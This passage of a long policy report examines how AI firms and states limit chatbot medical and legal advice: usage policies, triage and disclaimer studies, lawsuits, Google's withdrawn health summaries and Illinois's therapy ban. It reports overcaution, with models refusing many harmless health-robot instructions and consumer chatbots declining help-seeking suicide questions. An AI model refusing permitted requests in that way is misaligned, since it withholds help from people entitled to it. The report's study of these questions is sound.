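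OpenAI said it had not changed how the model behaved. Karan Singhal, who leads its health AI team, wrote that ChatGPT had "never been a substitute for professional advice" but would keep helping people understand legal and health information. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* describes the revision as essentially an attempt to limit liability. People who spread the rumour had confused a contract term with a query restriction in the product.

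The confusion was understandable, because the 2025 wording could be read to cover someone who asked about her own case. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Government, thought that if a user accused OpenAI of malpractice, the company might countersue her for breaking its terms.

The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) in force since 20 November 2026 is clearer. It prohibits "building or offering AI tools that provide others with tailored advice" that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. A tenant who asks ChatGPT whether her landlord can keep her deposit is not building a tool or advising anyone else, so the countersuit Roberts imagined would now be harder to bring. The same clause forbids customers to state or imply that the AI holds professional credentials, as the Character.AI chatbot did when it claimed to be a psychiatrist.

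A second rule prohibits automating "high-stakes actions" without human review in areas that include law, medicine and insurance. It covers decisions, transactions and submissions that materially affect someone's rights, safety or access to essential services. The rule doesn't require the reviewer to have a licence, and OpenAI doesn't specify whether the review must come before the action.

"Appropriate involvement" is just as vague, since it could mean reading every answer, checking a sample or helping to design the tool. Garfield's solicitor would satisfy any of these readings, but DoNotPay would not, because according to the FTC it had no lawyers testing its legal documents.

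These rules govern customers' use of OpenAI's services, not OpenAI's own conduct. A start-up that sells a symptom checker built on an OpenAI model therefore needs a licensed professional, while ChatGPT can answer the same question without one. A company selling a "robot lawyer" invites more reliance than a general assistant does, which could justify the difference. That justification became weaker in January 2026, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT in which people can connect their medical records. OpenAI says it is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, but people with a worrying symptom will probably use it to decide whether they need a doctor.

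OpenAI also has a practical reason not to apply its rule to itself. At the launch, it said that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. If each asked one question and a doctor took three minutes to check the answer, checking would take 11.5 million hours a week, the work of about 290,000 full-time doctors. Many of those questions will be about recipes or exercise, but even a tenth of the work would require far more doctors than any company could employ.

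### Anthropic's requirement of meaningful review

Anthropic's rule is more exact. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) required businesses that used Claude to give consumers legal, medical or financial advice to have a qualified professional in that field review the content first. Its *Usage Policy* (2024) extended the requirement to other areas, such as insurance and housing, and to decisions about individuals. Anthropic explained in its *Usage policy update* (2025) that the requirement applied only to consumer-facing output, not to dealings between businesses. A law firm could therefore buy a research tool built on Claude without the seller having to hire lawyers to check each answer, though the firm's own lawyers would still be accountable to the court.

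The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to the company's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). It no longer relies on the phrase "consumer-facing" and instead lists the kinds of recommendation that need review. In medicine, these include diagnosing a condition, adjusting a dose, and interpreting someone's symptoms or test results to decide how urgently they need care. In law, they include advising an individual on a specific matter and preparing documents for them to sign or file.

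A qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before it reaches an individual who might rely on it. The reviewer needs the training or experience to evaluate it, and a licence if the law requires one for the underlying activity. The reviewer remains responsible for the recommendation's accuracy.

Anthropic does not define "meaningfully", which leaves its requirement unclear in much the same way as "reviewed" does in California's AB 3030. Signing denials at 1.2 seconds each would presumably fail the requirement, but a doctor who carefully reads a faulty draft and misses the error would presumably meet it.

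Anthropic's disclosure rule is stricter than AB 3030's because its customers must tell people that AI helped produce the advice even if a professional has reviewed it.

The policy also lets an insurer pay a claim, or approve care that a clinician has ordered, without human review if the decision is wholly favourable and the law allows it. A partial approval needs a reviewer. This sensibly reserves experts' time for decisions where an error would hurt the patient, although an approval can also be a mistake if the treatment is unsafe.

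Another exemption could allow some of what the rule seems meant to stop. Anthropic exempts uses in which the model applies a fixed rule or formula and exercises no judgement about the individual. An insurer that used Claude only to match claims against a fixed list of accepted tests, as Cigna's software did, could argue that it was exempt. Its argument would be weaker if Claude had to interpret the patient's records to find the match.

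The table compares how the two policies apply to particular uses. It gives the most natural reading of each policy, and some entries are debatable.

| Use of the model | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| An app explains what a limitation period is | Allowed | Allowed, if users know they are talking to AI |
| An app tells customers whether they can still sue | A licensed professional must be appropriately involved | A qualified person must review the advice first |
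| A doctor approves an AI-drafted diagnosis for a patient | Allowed | Allowed, if the patient is told about the AI |
| AI renews a prescription and a doctor checks it later | Unclear | Not allowed |
| AI approves an insurance claim in full | Needs human review if the stakes are high | Needs no human review where the law allows |
| AI denies an insurance claim | Needs human review | Needs review by a qualified person |

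The prescription example shows that a supplier's contract can be stricter than a regulator's rules. Utah lets Doctronic move to retrospective review, but a company that did this with Claude would break Anthropic's rule, which has no general exemption for state-approved pilots. OpenAI can grant partners case-by-case exceptions if it is satisfied with their safeguards.

Anthropic's policy is less clear than OpenAI's about people who ask about their own situation. It applies to individuals who use the Claude app, and its review requirement applies to "anyone" who uses the product to make one of the listed recommendations. Taken literally, the requirement would mean that a woman who asks Claude about her own blood test needs a clinician to read the answer before she does. Anthropic almost certainly does not intend this, since Claude answers such questions and refused very few of the conversations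 in *HealthBench-Psych*.

### What the companies can see and punish

Both companies monitor use and can cut off a customer who breaks the rules. At Anthropic, a safeguards team does the monitoring, and it may also warn a customer or slow down or limit their access. OpenAI's customers can appeal.

OpenAI's changelog shows that developers once had to submit their applications for review and wait for approval before launching. In October 2022 OpenAI let them launch without waiting, and in November it stopped requiring them to register, relying instead on automated and manual monitoring. The old system resembled review before release, but it covered whole products and would not have caught an individual wrong answer.

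Monitoring works badly for this rule. A supplier can see a request for help with malware in the conversation, but the professional's review takes place in the customer's office after the model has answered. A draft letter could go to a solicitor who corrects it or straight to a client, and the supplier would see the same text either way. To find out which happened, it would have to audit the customer or investigate a complaint, and neither policy requires customers to send in records of their reviews.

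Neither policy gives the number of customers who have lost access for giving unreviewed medical or legal advice. Anthropic cites misuse involving influence operations, weapons development and surveillance as a reason for its 2026 changes. Its special access programmes, which verify users before adjusting safeguards, cover cybersecurity and life sciences but not medical or legal advice. Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), a commentary by an intellectual property firm, asks how Anthropic's safety teams will act on the terms in practice and whether contracts are a sufficient remedy. The firm also notes that a business with a public chatbot may be exposed when its users break the policy.

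The rules may still influence careful companies. Lawyers will read the supplier's terms before the hospital signs, and a customer who ignores the terms will find it harder to blame the supplier later, even if nobody enforces them. Brenda Leong, a lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Government, thinks OpenAI intended to shift as much responsibility as possible to users.

### When people use a chatbot to judge symptoms

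The largest relevant experiment suggests that people who need a chatbot's medical knowledge don't easily get it. Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, used ten medical scenarios written by doctors to test 1,298 people in the UK. Each person had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant a search engine.

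When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models named one in at most 34.5% of cases, somewhat less often than the control group. The models alone chose the right care in 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in at most 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

Part of the loss occurred because people often left out details that mattered. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in most conversations, but usually alongside wrong ones, and many users did not pick the right one for their final answer, which added to the loss. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and one was told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

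This is a serious problem for companies that use medical exam scores as evidence that a chatbot is safe for the public. An expert check would not fully solve it, because a doctor who reviewed only the final answer might approve reasonable advice about a headache without knowing that the user forgot to mention that it came on suddenly.

The study has two important limits. The participants weren't ill, so they may have tried less hard than someone in pain, although they also had no fear to impair their judgement. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. AMIE, which interviews patients instead of waiting for them to volunteer the facts, did well in the uncontrolled Boston study, which suggests that the failure at Oxford was partly due to the chatbots' design.

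### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

ChatGPT Health, a newer product, did badly at judging whether someone needs care now. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, wrote 60 cases across 21 areas of medicine and presented each in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms. They compared the 960 responses with the level of urgency that doctors had assigned.

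ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of its responses to emergencies. It recognised textbook emergencies such as a stroke or a severe allergic reaction. But it advised some patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes, or signs that their breathing was about to fail, to be seen within 24 to 48 hours. Its advice on borderline cases was much more likely to change, usually towards less urgent care, when someone close to the patient had minimised the symptoms. Race and sex had no significant effect.

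The automatic message directing suicidal users to a crisis line was also unreliable. It appeared more consistently when the patient described no method of self-harm than when they described a specific one, the reverse of what a clinician would want. Like the "hard stops" in Utah's pilots, such a trigger needs testing on the cases it is meant to catch.

OpenAI replied that the test didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, which is designed for follow-up questions, and that it continually updates the model. The first point is fair, because the test presented a complete case and asked for a recommendation. In a conversation, the chatbot might have changed its recommendation after asking a question such as "Are you short of breath at rest?" The 52% also comes from many versions of a small number of emergencies, so a few difficult cases could account for much of it. The result doesn't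 show that ChatGPT misses half of the emergencies its users have.

But the Oxford results make the reply less reassuring. Participants could talk with the models for as long as they liked, and it didn't help them choose the right level of care. The models alone also did much worse at judging urgency than at naming conditions, even when given all the facts. Two quite different tests therefore suggest that the models may identify an illness correctly but misjudge how urgently it needs care.

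*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) tested a tool built on GPT-4o at 15 clinics in Nairobi. The tool ran in the background and warned clinicians about possible mistakes. Across 39,849 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Some of the researchers worked at OpenAI or at the company that runs the clinics. Because the tool advised clinicians rather than patients, the result is encouraging evidence for using AI to check clinicians' work, but not for replacing them.

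To assess unsupervised use, researchers would have to compare what people do after asking a chatbot with what they would otherwise have done. Neither the Oxford study nor the triage test measured this, since nobody in them was making a real decision about whether to seek care.

### The disappearance of medical disclaimers

Chatbots used to remind people more often that they were not doctors. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, and showed 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin to those that could read images. They counted a disclaimer only if the model acknowledged that it was not qualified to give medical advice, so just telling the user to see a doctor did not count.

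| Share of answers with a disclaimer | Earliest models tested | 2025 models |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 26.3% (2022) | 0.97% |
| Medical images | 19.6% (2023) | 1.05% |

The strict definition makes the change look more complete than it may be. For example, the note FindLaw received with its contract recommended a professional but didn't say that ChatGPT was unqualified, so a similar note on a medical answer would not have counted. Telling a user with chest pain to call an ambulance is also more useful than telling her that she is talking to an AI, which she already knows.

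The study also doesn't show that people were safer when disclaimers were common. Users may skip a warning that appears on every answer, just as they skip cookie notices. A warning that appeared only when the model was likely to be wrong would be more useful, but the model would have to be able to detect those cases.

Still, the trend is awkward for companies that rely on such warnings in their defence. OpenAI says ChatGPT is no substitute for a professional. If that statement appears in the terms of use and on launch pages but hardly ever in an answer, the people who most need it are unlikely to see it.

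### Lawsuits over unlicensed legal advice

State licensing laws could force the companies to impose restrictions that their own policies don't. In March 2026 Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in a federal court in Chicago, accusing it among other things of practising law without a licence. Nippon had settled a dispute over disability benefits with Graciela Dela Torre. According to the complaint, she later showed ChatGPT a letter from her lawyer and asked whether he was misleading her. ChatGPT's answer reinforced her suspicion, and she dismissed him. She then used ChatGPT to draft a request to reopen the case and dozens of further filings.

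Nippon asked for $300,000 to cover its costs and $10 million in punitive damages. OpenAI said that the complaint had no merit.

The case is unusual because the company suing OpenAI received no advice from ChatGPT. It was Dela Torre's opponent and says it had to pay lawyers to answer baseless filings. A court would have to decide whether ChatGPT's answers amounted to legal practice and, if so, whether OpenAI was responsible for what Dela Torre chose to file. OpenAI can plausibly argue that she was responsible for her own filings, like anyone who represents herself.

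In an earlier suit, MillerKing, a small Illinois law firm, accused DoNotPay of practising law without a licence. A federal judge dismissed the case in November 2023 without deciding whether it had, because the firm had not shown that DoNotPay's service harmed it. Nippon can point to its legal bills as a more concrete injury.

Each side can draw on older disputes. Bloomberg Government recounts that in 2014 South Carolina's Supreme Court allowed LegalZoom to sell legal forms, because the company filled them in with what customers typed and so gave no legal advice. ChatGPT chooses the arguments, writes new text and will say whether a lawyer's letter seems wrong, which looks much more like advice. But a non-lawyer convicted in 1967 over a best-selling book on estate planning had the conviction overturned on free-speech grounds, though a book, unlike ChatGPT, can't tell a reader what to do about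 her own settlement.

Definitions of legal practice also differ from state to state, and some amount to little more than "what lawyers do". Anthony Davis, a legal ethics lawyer, points out that nobody thought Google was practising law when people searched for cases on it. He also thinks that OpenAI's disclaimer makes malpractice claims harder, because a client normally needs some kind of agreement that the other side would give legal advice. A claim of unlicensed practice doesn't need such an agreement, because it depends on what the company did.

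If such a claim succeeded, OpenAI could not realistically hire enough lawyers to review ChatGPT's answers, so it would probably have to restrict those answers. People who can't afford a lawyer would lose the most. They also run the greatest risk now, since people without lawyers account for most of the US cases in Charlotin's database. Roberts expects them to keep using ChatGPT for legal advice regardless of the terms.

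## Google's removal of AI summaries for some health searches

In January 2026 Google stopped showing AI answers to two questions about liver blood tests, after the Guardian reported that the answers could mislead people with serious disease. Google had blocked particular searches, so at first users could still get AI answers by rewording the question. Companies can also score every question with a classifier, train a model to refuse, or train it to give a limited answer. These methods differ in which harmful answers they let through and which good ones they withhold.

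### The Guardian's investigation

AI Overviews are summaries that Google's Gemini models write from web pages and that appear at or near the top of Google's search results. *Explaining AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) puts their audience at over two billion people a month. An analysis by Ahrefs, which sells search data, found that 44.1% of medical searches produced an AI Overview, more than double the overall rate (cited in Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian*).

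The Guardian ran a range of health searches and showed Google's AI summaries to charities and medical experts. One summary advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat food. Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and said it could leave patients too unwell for treatment. Another wrongly listed a pap test as a test for vaginal cancer. The mental health charity Mind said some summaries on psychosis and eating disorders could lead people to avoid seeking help.

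Google replied that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots and that the "vast majority" of its summaries were factual. The Guardian's examples show that some of the errors were serious. They can't disprove Google's claim about the majority, because a handful of bad answers to searches that reporters chose doesn't give an error rate.

### Why a normal range can mislead

In the liver example, the search was "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* quotes the Guardian's description of the answer as "masses of numbers, little context". The summary did not account for the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm* (Mathur, 2026) reports that medicines and existing illnesses also affect the values.

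If the summary gives 55 as the upper limit for a liver enzyme but the right limit for a particular woman is 35, her result of 48 will look normal when it is raised. She may also compare her result with the limit for a different test, because a liver function test is a group of blood tests.

Even a correct normal range for a test can mislead patients, because people with serious liver disease can have normal results. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, said in The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries* that the summaries failed to warn of this. Many people with liver disease have no symptoms until a late stage, so someone who feels well and sees a "normal" number has little reason to attend a follow-up appointment.

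Google said its own clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate". But every number in the list could be accurate and the answer could still be unsafe for someone deciding whether to see a doctor, so a reviewer who checked only the facts would have approved it.

### The two withdrawn summaries

On 11 January the Guardian reported that Google had withdrawn the summary for that question and for "what is the normal range for liver function tests". Searches for "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range", which abbreviate "liver function test", still produced summaries. TechCrunch tried these searches shortly afterwards and found no summaries, according to Geo News' *Google scraps AI Overviews for certain medical queries*. Google still offered to answer them in AI Mode, a separate AI search feature.

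Google left its cancer and mental health summaries in place and told the Guardian that they linked to well-known, reputable sources. This defence is weak because a summary can misstate the page it links to. SourceCheckup, an evaluation mentioned by Search Engine Journal, found that the cited sources did not fully support many of language models' medical answers.

iAfrica's *Google Pulls Some AI Overviews After Report Flags Misleading Health Information* reports that Hebditch welcomed the removal but called it "nit-picking a single search result". At the end of January, the British Liver Trust (2026) wrote of "improvements" in the liver summaries and did not mention their removal, so Google may have restored some in a better form. The Trust also cited a survey of the Patient Information Forum, whose members produce health information, in which 49% of respondents had seen inaccuracies or misinformation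 about their own subject in AI Overviews.

Google has continued to show AI summaries for some health searches since the removal. In August, a search for "what to do when I get blood cancer" produced a 270-word summary with a notice that it might contain mistakes, according to McPhee's *Charity websites hit by rollout of Google AI answers* (2026). In October, Google was extending drug advertising to AI Overviews, according to Schwartz's *Google Ads For AI Mode & AI Overviews May Show Pharmaceutical Drugs* (2026). The same month, some summaries on desktop lost the label that identifies them as AI Overviews, according to Schwartz's *Google AI Overviews Label Missing On Some AI Overviews* (2026).

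### Lists of blocked searches

Google did not explain how it withdrew the summaries. The Guardian's findings are consistent with a list of blocked searches, since some wordings lost their summaries while close variants kept theirs. Such a list takes little work to set up, and its effects are predictable. It affects only the searches on it, so it blocks few good answers but misses every wording that nobody has thought to add.

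A list of restricted searches also depends on someone noticing a bad answer. The British Liver Trust spotted the liver problem in early 2025, but the misleading summary was still appearing about a year later. The Guardian found that repeating a search could produce a different summary drawn from different sources, so a search that gives a seemingly safe answer when an expert tests it may give a dangerous one the next day.

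Blocking AI answers restricts users less in a search engine than in a chatbot. After the removal, people who searched for liver test ranges saw short excerpts from ordinary web pages, according to Gizmodo, so a nurse who wanted the numbers could still find them. But an excerpt can also show a range without context, so the removal may not have protected patients.

### Classifiers that score each question

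A classifier is a program that estimates how likely a question is to lead to a harmful answer and blocks the question if the estimate is above a set threshold. Because it responds to meaning as well as exact words, it could treat "lft reference range" and the longer question alike. Some companies also run a classifier on the answer, as Google does with AMIE's filter. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes several layers of safeguards for GPT-5, with checks on the input and filters on the content.

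Dangerous answers are rare, so a classifier meant to block them can block more good answers than dangerous ones. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 health questions would get a dangerous answer, and a classifier catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the rest. It would block 90 dangerous answers and 495 good ones, so about 85% of the blocked answers would be safe. If the company raised the threshold until the classifier flagged only 1% of safe questions, it would block 99 good answers but might catch only 60 dangerous ones. With the same classifier, the company can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

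### Models trained to refuse

A company can also train the model to refuse requests whose wording suggests that the user means harm, and to answer all others in full.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show how unstable that judgement can be. They asked o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, for the electrical specifications needed to set off a firework composition from a distance. o3 gave the figures when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused a slightly blunter request for the same information. The method therefore misses harmful requests in technical language and blocks innocent ones that sound alarming, such as a nurse's question about lethal doses of morphine.

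The liver question shows no sign of bad intent, so training a model to refuse requests that do gives it no basis for refusing this one. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026), which tested models on medical questions with deliberately false evidence, supports this concern. The false evidence often misled the models, and an automated judge found no refusals in 1,600 randomly chosen answers, even though some questions were potentially hazardous.

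### Safe completions

OpenAI replaced this all-or-nothing choice in GPT-5, released in August 2025, with what it calls safe completions. The model learns to choose among three responses: a direct answer, a general answer without the risky details, or a refusal that suggests alternatives. During training, one score from 0 to 1 measures how helpful the response is (*h*) and another how well it follows OpenAI's content policy (*s*). The model's reward is their product:

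$$r = h \times s$$

In a made-up example, a complete but risky answer scores 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, for a reward of 0.2. A bare refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general answer scores 0.6 and 1.0, for a reward of 0.6, so training favours it.

In OpenAI's tests, human reviewers compared answers to about 2,000 prompts from real ChatGPT use. They rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers safe, compared with 85% of o3's. They found GPT-5's answer more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3's in 32%. GPT-5 is also a stronger model, so Yuan and colleagues compared two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. The one trained on safe completions was more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%, and the two had similar safety ratings. The change in training seems to account for much of the gain in helpfulness.

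These are OpenAI's own tests. They covered topics such as crime, hate speech and private data, but had no category for medical or legal advice. The training also penalises answers that break the content policy, and a wrong answer may not break it. Confident but mistaken dietary advice for pancreatic cancer could get a high safety score unless the policy covered the mistake or the person grading the answer noticed it.

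For the liver question, a good limited answer would tell the user to compare her result with the range on her own laboratory report, and warn that a normal result doesn't rule out liver disease. This would have addressed most of Hebditch's objections without removing the summary, though it would disappoint a user whose report gave no range.

### How often models refuse harmless requests

Researchers have measured over-refusal since at least 2023, when Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, a set of prompts for finding exaggerated safety behaviour. The harder version of OR-Bench, a later test, consists of harmless prompts that models are prone to refuse. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) used 913 of them to test two models. More recent tests cover medical questions and health care robots.

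| Test | Model | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench, harder prompts | Mistral-7B | 1.33% |
| OR-Bench, harder prompts | SafeMoE-XL | 1.86% |
| Medical questions in nine languages | GPT-4o | 0.44% |
| Medical questions in nine languages | GPT-5.4 | 0.06% |
| Medical questions in nine languages | Gemini 3 Flash | 0% |
| Harmless instructions to a health care robot | Average of 72 models | 11.9% |
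| Harmless instructions to a health care robot | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.9% |
| Harmless instructions to a health care robot | Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.5% |

The medical questions come from *HealMed*. GPT-4o refused none of them in English or German, but 1.5% in Swahili and 2% in Zulu, a difference the average does not show. Swahili and Zulu speakers may also have fewer other sources of medical information.

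The robot figures come from *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026). Caution matters more for a model that controls a robot than for one that answers questions, because a robot's mistake could injure a patient immediately. But a robot that refuses a third of harmless instructions would be of little use on a ward, and refusing that often doesn't seem necessary for safety. The Claude, GPT-5 and stronger Gemini models had the lowest rates of carrying out harmful instructions, and most of them refused harmless ones no more often than less safe models did.

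Like *HealMed*, the OR-Bench test can miss partial refusals, because it compares only the opening of each answer with standard refusal phrases. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-point scale whose second point covers answers that hedge, leave out key details or offer a safe substitute. As companies move from refusals to limited answers, such answers will account for more of the lost information, which a simple count of refusals misses.

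### Suicide questions graded by risk

A good test has to measure both dangerous answers and needless refusals. In 2025 Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, did this with 30 questions about suicide. Thirteen mental health clinicians used a five-level scale to rate how risky it would be to answer each question directly. According to *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, the researchers asked GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each question 100 times.

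ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all declined the very-high-risk ones. Between these extremes, the chatbots made mistakes by answering some questions they should have declined and declining others they should have answered. 404 Media reports that ChatGPT gave direct answers to high-risk questions 78% of the time. According to PsyPost, ChatGPT also often declined to suggest online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, and Gemini often declined to give low-risk statistics.

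Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated the questions in March 2026 with newer models from five companies in a follow-up study, *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*. They asked every question through both the consumer chatbot, to which companies add instructions and filters, and the direct connection (API) that other businesses use to build services on the same models.

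| Risk of answering | Direct answers through the API | Direct answers in the consumer chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 100% | 99.1% |
| Low | 99.96% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 87.3% | 70.9% |
| High | 80.1% | 48.4% |
| Very high | 24.8% | 4.6% |

The added controls probably explain most of the difference, and they work best where the risk is highest. On one very high-risk question, Claude gave a direct answer in all 100 attempts through the API and in none through its consumer chatbot. A start-up that builds a counselling service on the API would have to add such controls itself. Gemini was an exception and gave slightly more direct answers in its consumer version.

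The controls also blocked direct answers to people asking for help. Two of the medium-risk questions asked for advice about suicidal thoughts, one from a person having them and the other from someone asking what to recommend to such a person. Across the five models, these questions got a direct answer in 995 of 1,000 attempts through the API but only 764 in the consumer chatbots. Grok's consumer version never answered either question directly, which accounted for 200 of the 231 fewer direct answers. Some of the indirect replies still named a crisis service, but a reply that opens with a refusal is a poor response to someone in danger.

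A company can also change how often its AI directly answers risky questions by releasing a new model. *Beyond Simulations* put the same 30 questions to three versions of GPT-5. The original answered 33.6% of the high-risk questions directly, GPT-5.1 answered 78.8% and GPT-5.2 answered 56.2%. Ash, a mental health chatbot, answered none of them directly. But Ash never gave a direct answer to 20 of the 30 questions, and clinicians rated only 11 of the 30 as high or very high risk, so at least nine of the questions it never answered directly were ones they considered less dangerous.

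### What happens after a refusal

None of these tests measures what people do after a refusal, which can cancel the benefit of a block. Suppose a chatbot's answers to a question would harm 10% of the people who ask it, and the company blocks the question. If 60% then ask an equally harmful chatbot, 20% see a doctor whose advice harms 2% of them, and 20% give up, which harms 15% of them, the overall rate of harm falls only to 9.4%. If giving up harms 20% instead, the block raises the rate to 10.4%. If giving up harms 15% but 60% see the doctor and only 20% try another chatbot, the rate falls to 6.2%.

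The wording of the refusal could affect which of these options people choose. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) examines how users and mental health professionals experience refusals in conversations about mental health, and warns that a badly designed refusal can add to a person's distress or make it harder to reach care. It also counts an answer that steers the conversation to another topic as a refusal. By that standard, some of OpenAI's safe completions would still feel like refusals to the user.

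Blood Cancer UK told McPhee that as AI Overviews spread, views of its leukaemia page fell by 53% and of its myeloma page by 32%, while views of its general information page held steady. The charity thinks people now get narrow facts from the summary. If so, removing a summary, as Google did in the liver case, should send some of them back to pages written by experts. The figures don't prove this, because people also began asking chatbots more health questions over the same period. Google could test it by withholding the summary from a random share of searches and comparing which pages people open and how many turn to AI Mode.

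## Illinois's ban on AI therapy

On 1 August 2025 the governor of Illinois signed a law banning AI therapy services for the state's residents. The ban covers every question a client might bring to an AI therapist, and only legislators can lift it. By comparison, Google withdrew its AI answers to only a few health searches and could restore them at any time.

### What the law counts as therapy

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* defines therapy as services provided to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health. Nobody may provide, advertise or offer such services to the public in Illinois unless a licensed professional conducts them. The word "improve" makes the definition very broad, since a meditation recording is also meant to improve mental health.

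The Act's definition of licensed professionals includes psychologists, social workers, counsellors, music therapists and psychiatric nurses, but not physicians. Taken literally, it would stop psychiatrists from offering psychotherapy, which legislators surely didn't intend. It also seems to exempt doctors from the Act's limits on how therapists use AI.

The Act has three exemptions:

- religious counselling by clergy
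- peer support from people who have been through mental illness or addiction themselves
- self-help and educational materials that are open to the public and don't purport to offer therapy

Only the exemption for self-help could plausibly cover a chatbot.

The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR) can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing, with the amount depending on the harm done. The Act doesn't specify whether a violation is a product, a user or a conversation. A company with 1,000 Illinois users could owe up to $10 million if each user counts as a violation, or up to $10,000 if the whole product counts as one.

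### What a licensed therapist may use AI for

The Act combines expert checks with query restrictions. Therapists may use AI to draft a treatment plan if they check the plan, but they may not use it to communicate with clients about their mental health, even if they check its output.

| Use of AI by a licensed therapist | Rule in Illinois |
|---|---|
| Scheduling, billing and messages about logistics | Allowed |
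| Writing therapy notes and keeping records | Allowed, with the client's consent if the session is recorded or transcribed |
| Finding trends in anonymised client data | Allowed, subject to the therapist's review |
| Recommending treatment or writing a treatment plan | Allowed only if the therapist reviews and approves it |
| Therapeutic communication with clients | Banned |
| Detecting emotions or mental states | Banned |
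| Making therapeutic decisions independently | Banned |

The therapist is fully responsible for everything the system produces. If a session is recorded, she must tell the client in writing that she will use AI and why, and the client must explicitly agree. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as agreement.

"Therapeutic communication" includes offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress, so a therapist can't have a chatbot coach a client between sessions, even if she reads the transcript every evening. The Act requires the licensed professional to conduct the therapy herself. That is stricter than the description in the Daily Herald's *Illinois bans AI therapy as some states begin to scrutinize chatbots*, which says the law bars companies from offering AI therapy "without the involvement of a licensed professional".

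The ban on detecting emotions could also rule out some useful tools. Software that read a client's messages and alerted her therapist to signs of suicidal thinking would arguably detect a mental state, even though the therapist would decide how to respond.

### Ash, Earkick and the word "wellness"

Slingshot AI launched the chatbot Ash in July 2025, after 18 months of development and 50,000 test users, according to the company's *Slingshot Launches Ash, the First AI Designed for Therapy* (2025). The company had raised $93 million. Within weeks of the ban, people in Illinois who tried to set up a profile got a message saying that Ash would not operate there while the state worked out its policy. The ban does not cover meditation guides such as Calm, according to Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025).

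A stressed person might open Ash or a meditation app to feel better. Ash adapts its replies to what the user tells it, so unlike a recorded meditation, it can give a vulnerable person a dangerous answer that nobody has seen before. That is a good reason to regulate the two differently, but the self-help exemption depends on what a company claims its product is, and the company can change those claims quickly.

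Earkick, another mental health chatbot, changed its website's description of the chatbot from "Your empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care", according to Newsday. Its chief executive, Karin Stephan, said "we're not diagnosing", but a service that only tries to improve someone's mental health also falls within the law's definition. Earkick encourages users to see a therapist if they get worse and has a panic button for calling a trusted relative or friend, but it won't call the police if someone mentions self-harm.

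In slides on the US Food and Drug Administration's website, Slingshot AI also describes Ash in softer terms, as a "consumer wellbeing app" for daily struggles such as stress and relationships.

If IDFPR judges products by their labels, the ban will keep people from mistaking a chatbot for a therapist but won't make the chatbot's replies safer. The agency will have trouble explaining why ChatGPT isn't covered if it instead judges products by what they do. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, asked whether a disclaimer on a website would be enough to comply. Mario Treto, who heads IDFPR, declined to discuss examples and said he would look at "the letter of the law".

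### Nevada and Utah

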